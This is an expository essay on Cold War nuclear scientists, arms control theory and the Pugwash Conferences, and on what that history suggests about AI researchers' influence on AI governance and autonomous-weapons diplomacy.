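# Cold War arms control scientists and Pugwash as a model for AI researchers' political influence

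## Cold War scientists, arms control and the comparison with AI

During the Cold War, scientists in the United States, the Soviet Union and several other countries tried to influence their governments' nuclear weapons policies. Some petitioned and lobbied. A smaller number advised political leaders in private, and from 1957 some also met colleagues from the rival bloc at the Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs, private international meetings on weapons and security. Scientists and academic strategists also developed ideas, such as "arms control" and "strategic stability", that governments still use when they discuss nuclear weapons. Since the 2010s, writers on the governance of artificial intelligence have asked whether AI researchers could gain a similar influence over their own technology. The answer depends a good deal on what the nuclear scientists achieved, which historians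 dispute.

### The scientists' movement of 1945–46

American scientists entered politics before the first atomic bomb exploded. In June 1945 seven members of the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, part of the Manhattan Project that built the bomb, wrote a secret report to the government on what would follow the war. Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945), in *The Franck Report*, argued that the United States could not keep its monopoly. British, French and Soviet scientists knew the basic physics, and the Soviet Union probably had uranium of its own. Other nations might need only three or four years to overcome the American head start. (The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.)

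The Franck Report of 1945 argued that a larger stockpile would not make the United States safe, because a rival who feared being outnumbered might feel an overwhelming temptation to attack first and without warning. Nuclear strategists emphasized the same idea in the following decades.

Franck and his colleagues therefore wanted the government to reveal the bomb to representatives of the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island, and then to seek international control. They outlined two forms of control. Inspectors could ration uranium ore so that no country had enough to make bombs, though this would also rule out nuclear power. Or countries could produce freely while inspectors accounted for every pound of uranium. A signed agreement would not be enough under either scheme, because no nation could stake its existence on trusting another to keep it.

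Five weeks later the physicist Leo Szilard, a member of Franck's committee, gathered 69 co-signers at the same laboratory. *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945) asked President Truman not to use the bomb on Japan unless he had published the surrender terms in detail and Japan had refused them. The signers conceded that circumstances might force the country to use the weapon. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's page on the *Szilard Petition*, neither Truman nor the Secretary of War saw it before the attack on Hiroshima. The CERN Courier recounts that the scientists who did have access to high officials, including Arthur Compton and Robert Oppenheimer, advised immediate military use. Scientists were therefore divided over the bomb from the beginning.

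The dissenters did better after the war, in the debate over who should control atomic energy at home. In October 1945 Truman urged Congress to pass the May-Johnson bill, which would have allowed military officers to run the new atomic commission. Anyone who shared atomic information would have risked a fine of up to $100,000 or five years in prison, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. The House committee planned a single day of hearings. Enrico Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and, with misgivings, Oppenheimer found the bill acceptable, but many scientists in Chicago and at the Oak Ridge laboratory in Tennessee objected, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*.

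Szilard and other objectors went to Washington, met members of Congress and won a second day of hearings. In November they and others founded the Federation of Atomic Scientists, which started with a small office and one secretary. According to Smith (1965), in *A peril and a hope*, they told the public that no country could monopolise the bomb or defend itself against it, and that an arms race would probably destroy civilisation. The League of Women Voters, the Farm Bureau and a large trade union federation supported them on civilian control. Truman dropped the bill. A Senate committee, advised by the physicist Edward Condon, wrote another, which gave five civilian commissioners control of production and of the weapons. Truman signed it on 1 August 1946.

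This was a real victory, though smaller than the scientists had hoped. They had wanted openness above all, but late amendments restored heavy penalties for disclosing nuclear secrets, according to The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. From the Eisenhower administration onward, the armed forces also took custody of nearly every weapon. The movement's larger aim, international control, failed altogether. OSTI, the US Energy Department's scientific information office, attributes the collapse of the negotiations to conflicts over national security and sovereignty. The scientists had won a domestic fight in which they had allies and Congress was undecided, but they had much less influence over a dispute between two great powers.

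### From petitioners to presidential advisers

The physicists' fame did not give them access to policymakers. In October 1945 Oppenheimer told Truman he felt guilty about the bomb, and Truman said afterwards that he never wanted to see Oppenheimer in his office again. *Eisenhower, scientists, and Sputnik* (Rigden 2007) describes the following years as a time when the military sought physicists' skills but policymakers ignored their views. In 1949 the Atomic Energy Commission's scientific advisers unanimously opposed developing the hydrogen bomb. Truman ordered it anyway. In 1951 he created a Science Advisory Committee but never asked it for advice, and its members nearly resigned together. According to LexisNexis, a bitter quarrel over Oppenheimer's security clearance further weakened the scientists by dividing them.

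The scientists' position changed after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Sputnik, on 4 October 1957. Eleven days later President Eisenhower met his neglected science advisory committee. Its chairman, the physicist I. I. Rabi, whom Eisenhower knew from Columbia University, told him that many of his decisions had a strong scientific component and that he needed his own science adviser. By December Eisenhower had appointed James Killian of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to that role, and the strengthened committee, now the President's Science Advisory Committee, had direct access to him.

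The committee's work on nuclear testing suggests how much access to the president mattered. In 1955 Eisenhower discussed a test ban with the physicists Edward Teller and Ernest Lawrence and the atomic commissioner Lewis Strauss, all of whom opposed it. Killian later appointed a panel under the physicist Hans Bethe to study whether the United States could detect Soviet tests, how the two arsenals compared and what a ban would do to the American weapons laboratories. In 1958, with one member dissenting, the committee recommended in principle that testing stop. Killian, Rabi and Bethe presented a ban to the president as a national advantage as well as a way to make the world safer, arguing that American weapons were better and that a ban would lock in the lead.

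Relations with the Soviet Union soured after it shot down an American U-2 spy plane in May 1960, and Eisenhower left office without his treaty. The Kennedy administration concluded a partial ban in 1963. Rigden, who also wrote Rabi's biography and admires these men, still calls their period of influence short and attributes their influence mainly to Eisenhower, who wanted their advice and acted on it. President Nixon did not want such advice, and he abolished the whole advisory apparatus in early 1973 after his science advisers had questioned his missile defence system and his supersonic airliner.

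### Arms control and disarmament

Between 1945 and 1960, the scientists' aim shifted from disarmament to arms control, along with a change in their political access. Disarmament means abolishing weapons. Arms control means limiting them, by explicit or tacit agreement, in ways that make war less likely or less destructive, and it can leave large arsenals in place. Usage varies, and the United Nations applies "disarmament" to both, according to the encyclopedia entry *Arms Control and Disarmament*. But the two policies can call for opposite measures.

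In *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization*, an essay first published in 1960, the economist Thomas Schelling (2005) accepted that each side would deter the other by threatening retaliation, and saw arms control as a way to make that arrangement safer. This might require fewer weapons, more weapons or different ones, and it might cost more money. For instance, each power could let the other build radar posts on its territory, so that both had better warning of an attack. Schelling even saw some value in weapons that could destroy cities but not missiles, because they worked like an exchange of hostages and gave neither side a reason to shoot first.

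None of this required trust, because each side had its own interest in avoiding a war started by panic or a false alarm. It did not always require a treaty either. When Schelling wrote, both powers had stopped testing nuclear weapons without a formal agreement, each apparently expecting that if it resumed, the other would too. He and Morton Halperin soon wrote the standard definition of arms control, which Arms Control Wonk's *Defining Arms Control* (2009) reproduces. They called it an "enlargement on the scope of military strategy", based on enemies' shared interest in avoiding a war neither wants, holding down the cost and risk of their competition, and limiting the violence if war comes.

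Supporters of disarmament replied that people who keep weapons eventually use them. Schelling granted that stable deterrence was a poor second best to a peaceful, disarmed world, but argued that disarmed countries could rearm, and that a little cheating brings a large advantage when everyone has few weapons. He was less confident about carrying out his own programme. Judging whether a particular limit helped or harmed took careful technical analysis, which experts would dispute and which quickly went out of date. A satellite that gave reassuring warning one year might help an attacker choose targets the next. This was awkward for negotiators, but it also meant that governments pursuing arms control would need continuing help from specialists, which a simple demand to abolish the bomb would not require.

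### Strategic stability and the argument against missile defence

The specialists' central idea was strategic stability, in which neither nuclear power gains by striking first or by building more weapons. Governments often use the phrase without defining it, as the Carnegie Endowment (2013) complained, and some people use it to mean little more than peaceful relations. The specialists' narrower concern was that in a crisis, if both sides' missiles were easy to destroy on the ground, each would have reason to fire first. A false radar signal could then start a war that nobody planned. The remedy, as the historian Benjamin Wilson explains in the Harvard Gazette's *Cold War arms-control pioneers perhaps weren’t peacemakers we thought they were*, was to put missiles in hardened silos and submarines so that both sides could retaliate even after a surprise attack.

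Some invented numbers illustrate the argument against missile defence, which looks harmless by comparison because an interceptor kills nobody. Country A has 1,000 warheads, and its rival, country B, can destroy 80% of them in a first strike, leaving A with 200. B then builds a defence that can stop all 200.

| What A does | Warheads reaching B without the defence | Warheads reaching B with the defence |
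|---|---|---|
| Fires first, with all 1,000 | 1,000 | 800 |
| Retaliates with the 200 that survive | 200 | 0 |

The defence stops only a fifth of the warheads in a full attack, which still ruins B, but it stops every warhead fired in retaliation. A modest defence is therefore most useful to a country that has already struck first, and in a crisis B's leaders might conclude that only attacking first would leave them unharmed. A's leaders can work this out too. They may lose all power to retaliate if they wait, whereas 800 warheads get through if they fire at once. Both governments now have a reason to strike first, even if neither wanted a war.

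The second effect is pressure to build larger arsenals. To get 200 warheads through again, A needs 400 to survive. If B can still destroy 80%, A must own 2,000, twice its original arsenal. A must build five more warheads for each additional one that B can stop, because only one in five survives. B then faces twice as many warheads and has reason to build a larger defence and more missiles of its own.

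The example simplifies real cases by assuming that the defence works perfectly and that leaders know the figures. A could also respond by hiding its warheads better. If 40% survived instead of 20%, the original 1,000 would be enough. The objection applies to defences that protect cities. Schelling noted that interceptors around missile sites might have the opposite effect, since they would help the missiles needed for retaliation survive. Uncertainty about the other side's strength tends to make matters worse. Schelling expected a government without good information to build against an exaggerated estimate.

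Robert McNamara, the US Secretary of Defense, brought this reasoning into government. His *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson* predicted that the Soviet Union would answer an American anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system with more offensive weapons, leaving the United States no safer. In June 1967 he explained this over lunch to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, whom the National Security Archive (2021) describes as "bemused". That September he warned publicly of an "action-reaction phenomenon" (U.S. Department of Defense, *McNamara Announces ABM Deployment*, 1967). Although he accepted this reasoning, he used the same speech to announce an ABM deployment, lighter than the nationwide system he argued against. Five years later the two powers limited such defences in the ABM Treaty.

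Donald Brennan, who edited one of the founding books on arms control, disagreed with his colleagues when they turned against missile defence. More recently, *Strategic Stability in a Three-Nuclear-Peer World* (Peters, 2026) argues that mutual vulnerability no longer applies when three powers have comparable arsenals, because any two together could gain the ability to disarm the third. This is a serious problem for a theory built around two players, but it does not show that the other two powers would fail to respond if the United States built a new missile defence.

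### Why AI researchers drew the comparison

AI researchers and writers on AI governance turned to this history because their situation resembles it in several ways. A fairly small number of specialists understand a powerful technology better than the officials who must make decisions about it, and some of them publicly warn about what they are helping to build. The leading developers are in the United States and China, whose governments distrust each other, and the nuclear case appears to show that distrustful governments can still accept limits. The comparison is imperfect because the Manhattan Project was a government program, whereas many leading AI researchers work for companies that compete to sell AI.

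Two terms recur in these discussions. An epistemic community is a network of recognised experts who share values, beliefs about causes, standards of evidence and a policy aim. Track II dialogue is unofficial policy talks between people from rival countries, called "Track 1.5" if officials also attend.

There are four competing views of this history and its lesson for AI. Scholars of epistemic communities hold that experts can change what governments want. Supporters of Track II dialogue stress contact across borders, through which scientists from rival countries can prepare agreements before their governments are ready to negotiate. *The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs* (Kraft and Sachse 2020) recounts that the twenty-two people who met in the Canadian village of Pugwash in 1957 hoped to do this. Wilson is more critical and argues that arms control scientists served the institutions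 they advised. On the fourth view, advice matters less and AI researchers' power comes from their labour, which their employers need and which they could withhold.

Much of the disagreement depends on four questions that evidence can help settle: whether the Pugwash scientists changed government policy, whether today's dialogues between Chinese and Western AI scientists reach decision-makers, whether researchers employed by AI companies can give independent advice, and whether AI researchers agree on what governments should do.

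## The view that expert communities change what governments want

Scholars of epistemic communities think experts can influence a government's goals as well as how it pursues them. A government may not know where its interests lie on an unfamiliar technical problem, and the specialists who explain the problem can change what it tries to achieve. Peter Haas (1992) gave this idea its standard form in *Introduction*, the opening essay of a special issue of the journal *International Organization*. He and the other contributors applied it to nuclear arms control, whaling, the ozone layer, food aid, banking regulation and trade.

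### What makes experts an epistemic community

Haas used the term "epistemic community" for a network of professionals with recognised expertise in a field and an authoritative claim to knowledge that matters for policy in that field. The members may come from several disciplines, but they share four things: values that give them a reason to act, beliefs about causes that they use to work out a policy's effects, standards for deciding what counts as knowledge, and a policy aim that they presumably think will leave people better off.

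The arms control specialists of about 1960 illustrate all four. They wanted to prevent nuclear war, and they believed that vulnerable missiles tempted both sides to strike first. They judged one another's arguments largely by calculation and game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Their policy aim was for both powers to adopt measures that made a first strike less attractive.

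Most groups that try to influence policy lack at least one of these elements. Economists, for instance, share methods and knowledge but do not all want the same policies. Members of a campaign group share values but may not agree on causes. Officials in a government agency have a budget to protect. In the dispute over whaling, Haas distinguished the whale scientists, who formed an epistemic community, from the managers of the whaling industry and the environmental lobbyists.

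Haas also suggested that experts would withdraw from a policy debate if new evidence undermined their beliefs about causes, whereas an interest group would carry on. This is hard to check, because the evidence seldom turns so clearly against one side. But he had a related example from the ozone dispute, in which atmospheric scientists employed by a company kept to their scientific conclusions although these went against the company's immediate economic needs. This single case suggests that someone who works for a company can still belong to an epistemic community, though it does not show that company scientists are usually independent.

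Nor do the members have to be right. Haas was studying their political influence, and he accepted that experts can agree on something false.

### How advice can change a government's interests

Haas's explanation of expert communities' influence starts with two kinds of uncertainty: a policy's success may depend heavily on what other governments do, and its consequences may be only partly possible to estimate. More facts do not remove either kind. An intelligence agency can count a rival's missiles, but a president cannot learn from the count how the rival will respond to a new American defence. For that the president needs a causal explanation, and will usually have to get it from specialists. Leaders do not always notice how little they understand, so they often ask specialists only after a crisis, as Eisenhower did after Sputnik.

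The advisers then interpret the problem. According to Haas, they can explain the likely results of each option, show how the problem is connected to other issues, help a government work out its own interests, and draft policies. Helping to define interests is the most ambitious of these roles. Missile defence shows how it might work. A president who thinks the problem is how to protect American cities will see every additional interceptor as a gain. But a president who accepted the specialists' argument that such a defence could provoke a first strike would conclude that the United States had an interest in the Soviet Union keeping its ability to retaliate, even though neither side had gained or lost a missile.

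Advisers can also influence a decision by explaining which policies would fail, which leaves politicians with fewer options to choose from.

Haas thought some leaders consult experts to justify a decision they have already made, and may blame the experts if it goes badly. But he thought these experts might still move policy toward goals the leaders had not intended.

In the final step, experts take posts in ministries, regulatory agencies and the secretariats of international organisations, where they can apply their ideas to routine decisions. The resulting habits of cooperation may outlast the balance of power that first made cooperation possible. Experts from a single country can also have this influence by persuading their own government, which can then try to persuade others.

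The US government employed 123,927 scientific and technical staff in 1954 and 238,041 in 1983, but Haas did not treat this growth as proof of influence. Earlier studies of American policy had found that scientists' effects were slight and temporary, and he accepted that the distribution of international power still limited what experts could achieve. Their advice also does not always favour cooperation. For international commodity agreements, new knowledge convinced governments that cooperating would bring no joint gains, and efforts to coordinate policy collapsed.

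### Adler's account of the ABM Treaty

In *The emergence of cooperation*, the special issue's article on the nuclear case, Emanuel Adler (1992) argued that an American epistemic community played a key role in creating the ideas and practice of nuclear arms control, and that the ABM Treaty grew out of these ideas. He compared the process to evolution. Experts produce competing ideas, a government selects some of them, institutions preserve those, and other countries may then adopt them.

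The ideas formed over about fifteen years. In 1946 the strategist Bernard Brodie wrote that the armed forces had existed mainly to win wars and that from then on their "chief purpose must be to avert them". Adler saw this as an early step towards arms control. Many physicists from the wartime laboratories went on advising the armed forces, often through "summer studies" of particular problems. They did not at first oppose strategic defence. In the early 1950s twenty or more physicists from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology worked on Project Charles, an air defence study which concluded that the United States could defend itself against Soviet bombers and should start promptly.

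Strategists at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that worked mainly for the US Air Force, approached the problem differently. The mathematical logician Albert Wohlstetter studied how easily a surprise attack could destroy American bombers and missiles before they left the ground, and this vulnerability became a preoccupation at RAND. Schelling and other economists contributed game theory, a way to analyse two enemies who each had to guess what the other would do.

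One of the scientists, the engineer Jerome Wiesner, was staff director of the Gaither study, a 1957 review of American defences. Adler quotes Wiesner's recollection, published in 1965, that the study convinced him it was not feasible to protect the American people in a global nuclear war. Wiesner concluded that as long as the Soviet Union tried to match the American effort, a major war would cause an enormous loss of life however much the United States spent on defence. This supports Adler's argument, because Wiesner says that analysis changed his idea of what defence policy could achieve. But by 1965 Wiesner was a well-known supporter of arms control, and he may have made the change sound neater than it was.

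The specialists never agreed completely. Some scientists still hoped for disarmament and accepted arms control as a temporary measure, whereas Schelling was sceptical that a disarmed world would be stable. Adler described the community as several factions with common ground against their rivals. Their main rivals were strategists who thought a country might fight and win a nuclear war by aiming at enemy forces and defending its own territory. If Adler is right, an epistemic community needs less agreement than Haas's definition might suggest.

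Political selection came with the Kennedy administration in 1961. Kennedy made Wiesner his science adviser and established the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, and Robert McNamara brought analysts from RAND into the Pentagon. According to Adler, most senior officers found the new theories "odd", because they seemed to imply that the United States should perhaps not even target Soviet forces. But people who had developed the ideas in the 1950s, or had learned them from those who did, now held posts where they could apply them. The government later based its negotiations with the Soviet Union on these ideas.

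The ideas also had to spread to the Soviet side. In technical talks during the late 1950s, Western delegates often expected to persuade their Eastern counterparts by logical argument. Private meetings, including Pugwash, were another way to spread the ideas. By 1972 both governments had signed a treaty based on reasoning that Kosygin had apparently found baffling five years earlier.

If Kennedy already favoured arms control, he would naturally have chosen advisers who agreed with him, and they might have helped him pursue his aims without changing them. Adler's evolutionary comparison partly answers this objection, because a president can only select from ideas that somebody has developed. Without the work of the 1950s, Kennedy could still have wanted to reduce the danger of war, but he would have had no detailed programme for doing so.

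### Why interests and military power may not be enough

Adler presented his account as an alternative to structural realism, the theory that states' behavior depends mainly on how power is distributed among them. A structural realist might say that by the late 1960s each superpower could destroy the other, so both had an interest in limiting their competition and acted on it. The political scientist Steve Weber made a version of this argument in 1990, when he argued that the superpowers had become joint custodians, a role that set them apart from all other states.

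Adler's objection starts from the fact that no two nuclear powers had ever fought a nuclear war, so leaders could not learn from experience how one would start, whether they could control it or what would prevent it. Their expectations came instead from experts' theories and abstract models. The military facts did not settle which policy to adopt, because rival groups of experts looked at the same weapons and disagreed about whether to restrict defences or build them.

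This argument is more convincing about what the agreement contained than about why there was one. Both governments faced the cost of large defences that might not work, so they had ordinary reasons to limit them and might have reached some agreement without any theory of strategic stability. It is harder to see why they would have agreed to leave their cities exposed unless somebody had persuaded them that defending those cities was dangerous. Haas made a similar point about structural theories, complaining that many of them explain little about what governments agree to do.

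Adler did not think the specialists had a true science of nuclear war. He put "scientific" in quotation marks when describing their theories and quoted the historian Margaret Gowing, who found that the scientists of the atomic era had turned out "remarkably like the politicians", in that they could be wise or foolish and could change their minds very quickly. The specialists' influence depended on leaders believing that they understood the subject, and nobody could test most of their theories without a nuclear war.

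### The conditions for persuading governments

Most scholars who took up Haas's idea studied one case at a time. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, grouped what several of these studies had suggested into five conditions that make experts more persuasive.

1. The issue is uncertain, because it is new or complex, and politically prominent. It also helps if leaders are unhappy with existing policy.
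2. The experts have access to all the top decision-makers they need, and can anticipate what other participants will want and do.
3. They intervene early, while people are still settling the terms of the debate, or they work on a technical phase of policy and leave broad political beliefs alone.
4. They form a coalition that is more cohesive and certain of its aims than its competitors, with high professional status and shared norms.
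5. The policy field is coherent. It has respected quantitative data, it concerns natural systems more than social ones, and the experts' goals are compatible with those of existing institutions.

The arms control specialists met most of these conditions. Nuclear strategy was new, Wiesner and others had access to the president, and the specialists could support their arguments with figures for missiles and warheads. They fit the third condition less well. They intervened early, but persuading a superpower to leave its own cities undefended was more than a technical detail.

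Ronald Krebs, one of the critics Cross answered, doubted that experts often have this kind of influence. He accepted that they might dominate decisions about the consequences of pollution or the details of using military force, but he thought leaders seldom relied on them to understand basic issues in international relations. Cross replied that experts often work inside government, where access is not a problem. That describes Kennedy's Washington well, but it does not entirely answer the criticism, because a leader can give experts an office and still decide the large questions without them. If Adler is right about the ABM Treaty, though, the treaty is an important exception to Krebs's argument.

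Cross's own hypothesis was that cohesion matters most. On this account, a group becomes cohesive through demanding selection and training, frequent meetings, shared professional norms and a common culture. Informal meetings in small groups are especially useful. National ambassadors to the European Union, for instance, receive instructions from their governments and could simply bargain on their behalf. Cross found that the ambassadors' common culture was strong enough that they instead tried to convince their governments of the benefits of acting together.

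Agreement on the facts can matter just as much. For much of the nineteenth century, scientists disagreed about whether a microbe or foul vapours caused cholera. Once they reached a consensus in the late 1890s, governments were able to adopt international sanitary guidelines for the first time. Doctors had an easier task than nuclear strategists because they could observe and compare many outbreaks of cholera.

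James Sebenius and Claire Dunlop raised a different objection, which Cross also discusses. Experts who want to change policy have to join political coalitions, and they may then win by bargaining, like everyone else, rather than because of what they know. It would then be hard to tell from a successful outcome whether anyone had changed their mind.

The five conditions are therefore reasonable things to check in a group of experts, but not a formula for predicting its success. They come from separate studies, many about the environment or European integration, and nobody has shown how much each one matters or whether a group can succeed without some of them.

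### Arms control for military AI

Several writers have applied these ideas to artificial intelligence. Matthijs Maas (2019), in *How viable is international arms control for military artificial intelligence?*, asked whether governments could limit military AI when many observers expected an arms race. He drew three lessons from nuclear weapons. Norms, once institutions adopt them, can slow or counter the spread of a weapon. Organised epistemic communities can effectively "catalyze arms control". And many military uses of AI will remain prone to "normal accidents", failures that complex systems occasionally produce even when nobody has made an unusual mistake.

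The third lesson would give such a community a difficult task. Governments and campaigners often propose keeping weapons under "meaningful human control". Maas argued that such assurances are largely inadequate, because a person nominally in charge of a complex system may be unable to prevent an accident. If Maas is right, experts would have to persuade governments that a popular safeguard is insufficient. That would mean changing how governments understand the problem, as the arms control specialists tried to do with missile defence.

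Belfield (2020) reported in *Activism by the AI Community* that Maas and the strategy scholar Kenneth Payne both questioned whether experts on military AI were a coherent enough community to play the role that nuclear scientists and strategists had played in the ABM Treaty. Payne had written about military AI in the journal *Survival* in 2018.

Experts cannot need complete agreement to influence governments, because the arms control specialists disagreed about disarmament. They still agreed that defending cities would provoke the other side to build more missiles. This causal claim implied a specific limit that negotiators could write into a treaty. Experts on military AI would need something comparable, such as an agreed account of which systems make war more likely or harder to control, because general concern about the technology would give negotiators little to put in a treaty.

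### How Belfield judged the AI community in 2020

Haydn Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, checked each of Cross's conditions and concluded that AI experts met them. His "AI community" extends well beyond AI researchers to include campaigners, staff of non-governmental organisations and some other technology workers, mostly in the United States and Europe. He was close to the people he studied, as an associate fellow of one of the research centres he listed among the community's achievements.

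Much of Belfield's evidence came from conferences and open letters. In January 2015 a conference in Puerto Rico on the safe and beneficial development of AI led to a research agenda and an open letter, which more than 8,000 people signed. Another open letter that July expressed concern about autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without human intervention. By the time Belfield wrote, 4,500 AI and robotics researchers had signed it. A second letter on these weapons followed in 2017. A conference at Asilomar, California, in January 2017 produced a set of AI principles, which several thousand researchers signed, and other groups soon published more than a dozen other sets.

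The table gives Belfield's judgment on each condition, and what he expected to happen next.

| Condition | Judgment in 2020 | Expected change |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertain and prominent issue | Met. The effects of AI were new, complex and increasingly political. | The sense of crisis might fade, but the issue would remain complex. |
| Access and anticipation | Met. The community had access to company and political leaders and had anticipated national positions in the weapons talks. | Access would continue. Whether the community would keep anticipating others' moves was uncertain. |
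| Coherent policy field | Met. There were respected data on bias and on the errors of AI systems. | Data would improve, but there would be none on the human cost of autonomous weapons until someone used them. |
| Early or technical phase | Met. Activism in 2015 had helped set the terms of debate. | The terms would become more fixed, though new capabilities might raise new questions. |
| Credible and cohesive coalition | Met in some respects. The community agreed that companies and governments should take the issues seriously. | Uncertain. Supporters of military work might prove more cohesive. |

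Belfield thought the opportunity for influence might be shrinking but was unlikely to disappear, and he identified the community's cohesion as a key question for further research. He also analysed AI workers' bargaining power as a separate source of influence.

Belfield judged the present more generously. According to Cross's summary, experts are more persuasive about natural systems, such as the environment, than about social ones. Belfield changed "natural" to "technical", which made the condition much easier for AI to meet. An AI system is certainly technical, but its effects depend on the companies, armies and individuals who use it, and unlike the atmosphere, they can change their behaviour in response to a rule.

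The evidence of cohesion is also limited. It is much easier to agree that governments should take a danger seriously than to agree on what they should prohibit. Thousands of signatures show widespread concern, but not that the signatories had the shared beliefs about causes that Haas's definition requires, or that they would have supported the same treaty.

The timing makes the letters' effect hard to measure. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition seeking a ban on autonomous weapons, began in early 2013. Later that year, governments agreed to discuss the weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. The first letter came more than a year and a half after that, so it could not have put the issue on the agenda, though it may have helped keep it there. Belfield had a stronger case for the influence of the community as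 a whole, because many of its members belonged to the campaign and some talked privately with diplomats.

Belfield's example from the European Union is stronger evidence of influence. The European Commission appointed 52 experts from universities, companies and civil society, who wrote ethics guidelines and policy recommendations. Margrethe Vestager, a European commissioner, then strongly indicated that the EU would base its coming regulation on their work. This closely follows the process Haas described, since officials faced a new subject, asked specialists to define it and planned to use their answer in law. The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024. But only some of the 52 were AI researchers, and the Commission had chosen them all, which raises the same difficulty as Kennedy's choice of advisers.

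### What became of the autonomous weapons talks

In 2020 Belfield acknowledged that the community had not secured a ban on autonomous weapons, but he thought the campaign's prospects looked similar to those of the campaigns against landmines and cluster munitions at the same stage. Both of those campaigns had won a treaty about five years after they began. The campaign against autonomous weapons was already seven years old, and it has since fallen much further behind.

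Parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons decide by consensus, so a single government can block an agreement. In 2021 the United States, Russia and others opposed a binding treaty on autonomous weapons, and the parties failed to agree to negotiate one. Two years later they gave a group of government experts until 2026 to work out the elements of a possible agreement, and left open whether it would be binding. In December 2024, 166 countries voted in the UN General Assembly for further consultations. Governments were still working through draft text in 2025, twelve years after the campaign against these weapons started.

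The experts did help make autonomous weapons a regular subject of diplomacy, and most governments now say they want some kind of rule. But the case fits Haas's warning that experts' influence depends on the distribution of power. The ABM Treaty needed the consent of only two governments, both of which came to want it, whereas an agreement from the talks on autonomous weapons needs the consent of every participating government, including several that are developing the weapons.

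Campaigners against landmines and cluster munitions got past a similar deadlock because sympathetic governments negotiated treaties outside the convention, without the main military powers. The campaigners could also point to many dead and injured civilians. Supporters of a ban on autonomous weapons had much less evidence of this kind, as Belfield had expected, and were asking governments to give up weapons whose military value those governments were only beginning to discover.

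### AI safety and lasting influence

Later writers have applied the same view to AI safety more generally. Eoin McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear Arms Control Policies and Safety in Artificial Intelligence*, considered epistemic communities as important for AI as they were for nuclear weapons. But he warned that AI experts are closer to commercial interests than the nuclear scientists who worked on government programmes, and that large sums of money might compromise some AI experts.

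McNamara's example of success is the Biden administration's change of policy in October 2023. The administration had relied on voluntary safety guidelines, which experts criticised as inadequate, but then issued an executive order that imposed requirements on companies. McNamara thought the experts had contributed to the decision. They certainly had access, and they were working on a new and prominent issue whose rules were still unsettled.

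Their success was brief, because President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025. A new president can revoke an executive order without asking Congress or another country. Arms control specialists also lost their access to the White House when Nixon abolished his science advisory committee in 1973. But the United States had already ratified the ABM Treaty, which remained in force until the US withdrawal in 2002.

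## The view that scientists from rival countries can prepare agreements

Adler treated Pugwash as one of several routes by which American ideas about arms control reached the Soviet Union. Supporters of Track II dialogue give such meetings a larger role. If an official negotiator mentions a possible concession, the other side may treat it as an offer, and opponents at home may treat it as weakness. A scientist who doesn't represent a government can suggest the same concession informally without committing a government to it. If scientists from both sides can work out which limits are technically feasible and which ones each government might tolerate, officials can start from that work when they are ready to negotiate.

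### The Russell-Einstein Manifesto and the first conference

In March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb in the Pacific, and the explosion was much larger than expected. Fallout gave radiation sickness to the crew of a Japanese fishing boat outside the exclusion zone, and one man died. Kraft, Nehring and Sachse (2018) describe in *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War* how this accident drew worldwide attention to the new weapon and stirred scientists who already opposed the arms race.

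A few weeks later the philosopher Bertrand Russell met the physicist Joseph Rotblat at a BBC television programme on the hydrogen bomb, as Rotblat recalled in *Bertrand Russell and the Pugwash Movement*. Rotblat had worked on the Manhattan Project and left when it became clear that Germany was not building a bomb. British Pugwash calls him the only scientist who left the project on moral grounds.

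Russell, a firm anti-communist, drafted a public statement in close cooperation with the French physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie, a communist who led the World Federation of Scientific Workers. Russell read the statement to the press in London on 9 July 1955, and it became known as the Russell-Einstein Manifesto. Its eleven signatories included nine Nobel laureates, among them Albert Einstein, who signed shortly before his death. Only one signatory, Leopold Infeld from Poland, lived in the Eastern bloc. The signatories warned that the hydrogen bomb put humanity's survival in doubt, urged governments to settle their disputes peacefully, and asked scientists to meet and discuss the danger.

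According to Rotblat (2001), relations between Soviet and Western scientists hardly existed while Stalin was alive. Plans for a joint conference began soon after Stalin died in 1953. Russell kept the conference separate from Joliot-Curie's federation because he wanted it to look politically neutral. The organisers hoped to meet in New Delhi in January 1957, but the Suez Crisis made travel too uncertain. They then reconsidered an offer from Cyrus Eaton, a rich Cleveland industrialist, to pay for everything if they met at his lodge in Pugwash, the Canadian village where he was born.

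Twenty-two scientists from ten countries met in Pugwash, Nova Scotia, in July 1957. They adopted three aims: to influence governments, give scientists a channel of communication and educate the public.

### Invitations, privacy and working groups

A small Continuing Committee ran Pugwash from December 1957. Its first members were Russell, Rotblat, the British physicist Cecil Powell, the Soviet physicist Dmitri Skobeltsyn and Eugene Rabinowitch, an American biophysicist who edited the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. In 1958 the committee grew to nine, with three members each from Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union. It chose the place and topics for each meeting and invited the guests, often on the recommendation of someone who had already attended. Nobody could join Pugwash as a member, and an invitation one year did not guarantee another.

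Rotblat did most of the organising, as secretary from 1957 and then as secretary general until 1973. In a speech that Pugwash (2000) published, he said he was the only person who had attended all fifty of its annual conferences.

Participants came as individuals, "representing nobody but ourselves" in Rotblat's words. A conference usually lasted three to five days. The scientists circulated papers beforehand, debated them, and agreed not to reveal who had said what. The committee set aside small rooms for unplanned conversations and arranged banquets, concerts and walks partly because people talk more freely on such occasions.

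The committee called this arrangement "private but not secret". Reporters could not attend the discussions, but the committee issued a statement of findings and recommendations and sent the proceedings to heads of state and past participants. Scientists with political contacts also reported to their own governments more discreetly.

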